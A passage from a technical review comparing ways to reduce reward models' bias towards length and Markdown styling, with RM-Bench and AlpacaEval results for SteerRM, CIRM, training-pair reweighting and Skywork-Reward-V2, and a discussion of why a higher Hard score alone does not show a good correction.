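| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | −4.2 | −1.5 | +3.4 |
| Average | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 |

A reward model built on Gemma 2 2B gained 5.7 points on Hard and lost 4.3 on Easy. The method requires no retraining, only an autoencoder that fits the reward model's base model. In the layers used, converting activity into features and back changed rewards by 0.65 to 1.14 points even without removing any features, so this conversion error may explain some of the small losses on Normal.

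Much of the reliance on style remains after correction, with the Tulu model scoring 86.4% on Easy and 44.2% on Hard. This is unsurprising because *SteerRM* targets only markup, and most Hard comparisons also differ substantially in length.

The second method, CIRM, comes from Shinoda and colleagues. It selects the neurons that their search, described earlier, linked most strongly to bold text, length and three other surface features. When the model scores a response, CIRM holds each selected neuron at its median value, so the neuron's value no longer varies between responses. CIRM does this to 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a small reward model, and 0.085% of those in FsfairX.

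The effects on RM-Bench are small and mixed. GRM gained 1.9 points on Hard and lost 0.5 on Easy. FsfairX moved opposite to the intended direction, losing 0.8 on Hard and gaining 0.5 on Easy. Shinoda and colleagues suggest this may be because CIRM changed so few of its neurons.

### Policies trained with a corrected reward model

Shinoda and colleagues also tested whether the correction improves policies. They used the reward models to rank five responses to each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it with DPO on the best and worst responses. For comparison, they also tested a length penalty that subtracts 0.001 reward points per character. Each cell gives the result with no correction, with CIRM and with the length penalty.

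| Policy, reward model | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GRM | 37.5 / 41.9 / 44.5% | 47.5 / 50.1 / 40.2% | 7.45 / 7.53 / 7.29 |
| Llama, FsfairX | 37.8 / 39.5 / 44.0% | 49.7 / 51.2 / 46.9% | 7.64 / 7.62 / 7.60 |
| Gemma, GRM | 58.8 / 59.2 / 61.5% | 57.2 / 56.6 / 50.0% | 8.01 / 7.89 / 7.84 |
| Gemma, FsfairX | 55.3 / 57.8 / 61.0% | 58.6 / 60.5 / 54.6% | 8.07 / 8.15 / 8.16 |

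CIRM raised the length-corrected win rate in all four cases, by 0.4 to 4.4 points, and the raw win rate in three. The length penalty raised the length-corrected rate more than CIRM did in every case but lowered the raw rate, so which correction looks better depends on whether one thinks the judge rewards length too much. GPT-4 models judged both benchmarks, and their bias towards formatting may have affected the results.

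CIRM did little to reduce the preference for bold text. FsfairX ranked the response with more bold higher in 67.1% of the pairs that differed in bold. The figure was 68.3% with CIRM and 59.3% with the length penalty. The pattern was the same in Gemma's answers to the MT-Bench questions, which averaged 14.8 asterisk pairs (two make one bold phrase) before DPO and 21.2 after DPO with GRM. The average after DPO was 20.1 with CIRM and 18.3 with the length penalty.

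A penalty that doesn't measure bold text reduced it more than a method aimed partly at bold, probably because shorter answers contain fewer bold phrases.

### Reweighting the training pairs

*Patterning in Practice* changes how much each training pair counts. It first estimates each pair's susceptibility, meaning how a benchmark loss would change if the pair had more weight. Retraining the model once per pair would be impossibly expensive, so the researchers take the trained reward model, make many small random changes to its parameters that keep the training loss low, and record which losses rise and fall together:

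$$\chi_j = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi,\; \ell_j - L\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the loss on part of RM-Bench, $\ell_j$ is the loss on training pair $j$, and $L$ is the average training loss. If $\ell_j$ tends to fall when the Hard loss falls, giving that pair more weight should improve performance on Hard. The researchers then solved for weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, and used those weights to train a new reward model. The calculated weight was negative for 5.3% of the 74,508 Skywork pairs, so they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs.

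For Gemma 2 9B, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points to 56.6%, and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0 points to 73.6%. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, fell by 1.4 points. The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, so the gain in Hard accuracy may overstate the improvement on other data. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

The averages hide large differences between types of prompt. Results on code hardly changed. In chat, Easy and Hard accuracy became almost equal, at 65.5% and 65.9%, but Normal accuracy is higher, at 74.3%. If style no longer affected the rewards, all three scores should be about the same. More likely, style still moves individual rewards, but now about as often against the elaborate answer as in its favour.

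The worst result came from harmless requests that sound harmful, where the correct response answers and the incorrect one refuses. Easy accuracy on these fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced most of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal loses to an answer at least twice as long. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and reversed more than a quarter of them, apparently because a reward model can learn from them that longer is better. But it can also learn from them not to favour needless refusals. Restoring their weight to 1 limited the fall to 13.3 points and left the Hard gain intact.

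Setting a separate target for each type of prompt almost eliminated the problem. Easy accuracy on harmless requests fell by only 1.7 points. Overall, Hard accuracy rose by 10.2 points, but Easy accuracy fell by 5.6 and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 4.3.

The correction with the simpler target seems to act on length rather than formatting. A pair's weight tends to be lower when the chosen response is longer (correlation −0.23). The weight is also slightly lower when the chosen response has more bullets or numbered items, but this relationship disappears among pairs of similar length.

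Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors. Developers can reuse the weights to some extent. Reusing them raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Better data on a large scale

*Skywork-Reward-V2* relies on better labels rather than a special correction. It combines human supervision with language-model judges guided by humans, which lets it cover millions of pairs. The 8B version ranked first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks tested, and the 1.7B version beat the best existing 70B model on average. Few developers could afford to collect and check that much data.

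The Hard score of 86.5% reported for the Llama version is far higher than any the corrections achieve without reversing the preference for style. The Qwen3 versions score much lower, so curation alone doesn't guarantee a high Hard score. A high Hard score also doesn't mean that every format gets a sensible reward, since the Llama version deducts 2.20 points for emoji.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested three models from this series and two others, and found that biases involving length, sycophancy and the style of particular language models persist. For the simpler biases, it trained a linear probe to detect the bias in the model's internal activity, then removed the direction the probe uses.

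Little of this work covers emoji. In the earlier experiment that inserted emoji into safe and unsafe responses, 500 corrective pairs did not remove the model's reliance on emoji. Correcting a reward model that penalises emoji would require raising the reward it gives to responses that contain them, and none of the methods above attempts this.

### When a lower Easy score is a loss

Let $c$ be the reward for correctness and $s$ the reward for a more elaborate style. The correct answer then leads by $c+s$ on RM-Bench's Easy split, $c$ on Normal and $c-s$ on Hard. Reducing $s$ to zero should lower Easy accuracy and raise Hard accuracy until both match Normal accuracy, which should stay the same. If Easy accuracy falls towards the Normal score, the model is therefore losing comparisons it had been getting right only because of style.

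If Easy falls below Hard, $s$ has become negative and the model favours plain or short answers. If Normal falls, the correction has made the model worse at judging content.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SteerRM*, Tulu model | 91.9 → 86.4% | 73.8 → 73.6% | 33.9 → 44.2% |
| *SteerRM*, Tulu model, features selected on a Skywork model | 91.9 → 54.2% | 73.8 → 63.4% | 33.9 → 62.3% |
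| Subtracting the average effect of Markdown, Skywork model | 88.9 → 20.8% | 74.9 → 54.0% | 47.3 → 81.5% |
| Subtracting the reward predicted from length, FsfairX | 88.4 → 59.6% | 75.7 → 74.1% | 49.8 → 80.1% |
| Reweighting, Gemma 2 9B, all prompts | 87.6 → 73.6% | 70.6 → 69.1% | 42.4 → 56.6% |
| Reweighting, Gemma 2 9B, harmless requests | 96.3 → 52.2% | 92.2 → 75.4% | 74.9 → 89.1% |

The first row shows a shortcut being partly removed. The second row uses the same method with features selected on a different reward model. Its Hard gain is almost three times as large, but the Tulu model became worse at comparing answers in the same style. The third row uses a cruder method that *SteerRM* tested for comparison, which subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain responses from the model's internal activity. Among the rows that cover all prompts, it has the highest Hard score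 but the least useful reward model, which is barely better than guessing when two answers have the same style.

Shinoda and colleagues tested a length correction for FsfairX that leaves the Normal score almost unchanged but reverses the preference for style. The effect of reweighting appears moderate when averaged across all prompts, but the last row shows a reversal on harmless requests.

A high Hard score therefore doesn't prove that a correction is good, because a model can get one by scoring elaborate answers lower. The test in *BiasReducer* (2026) has the same weakness. It uses only Arena pairs where the user preferred the shorter response and the other response was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much Markdown. A model that always chose the shorter response would get every pair right. Adding pairs where users preferred the longer, more formatted response would expose such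 a model.

Even equal scores on Easy, Normal and Hard don't show that a correction is the right size, because RM-Bench labels answers by correctness and can't detect the loss of formatting that readers want. If individual readers choose the structured version of an answer 75% of the time, the matching reward gap is 1.10 points. A reward model corrected to a gap of zero is then as far from those readers' preferences as one with a gap of 2.20. The loss would be greatest for prompts like the how-to questions. He and colleagues found that RM-Mistral-7B favours answers broken into ordered steps, but they regard that as a real improvement and chose not to correct it.

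Developers could use the human judgements that Bharadwaj and colleagues collected to decide how strongly to correct for structure. They would retrain the reward model with different amounts of counterfactual data and keep the version whose reward gaps best match how often people chose the structured answer, even if that version still scores the structured answer higher well over 50% of the time.
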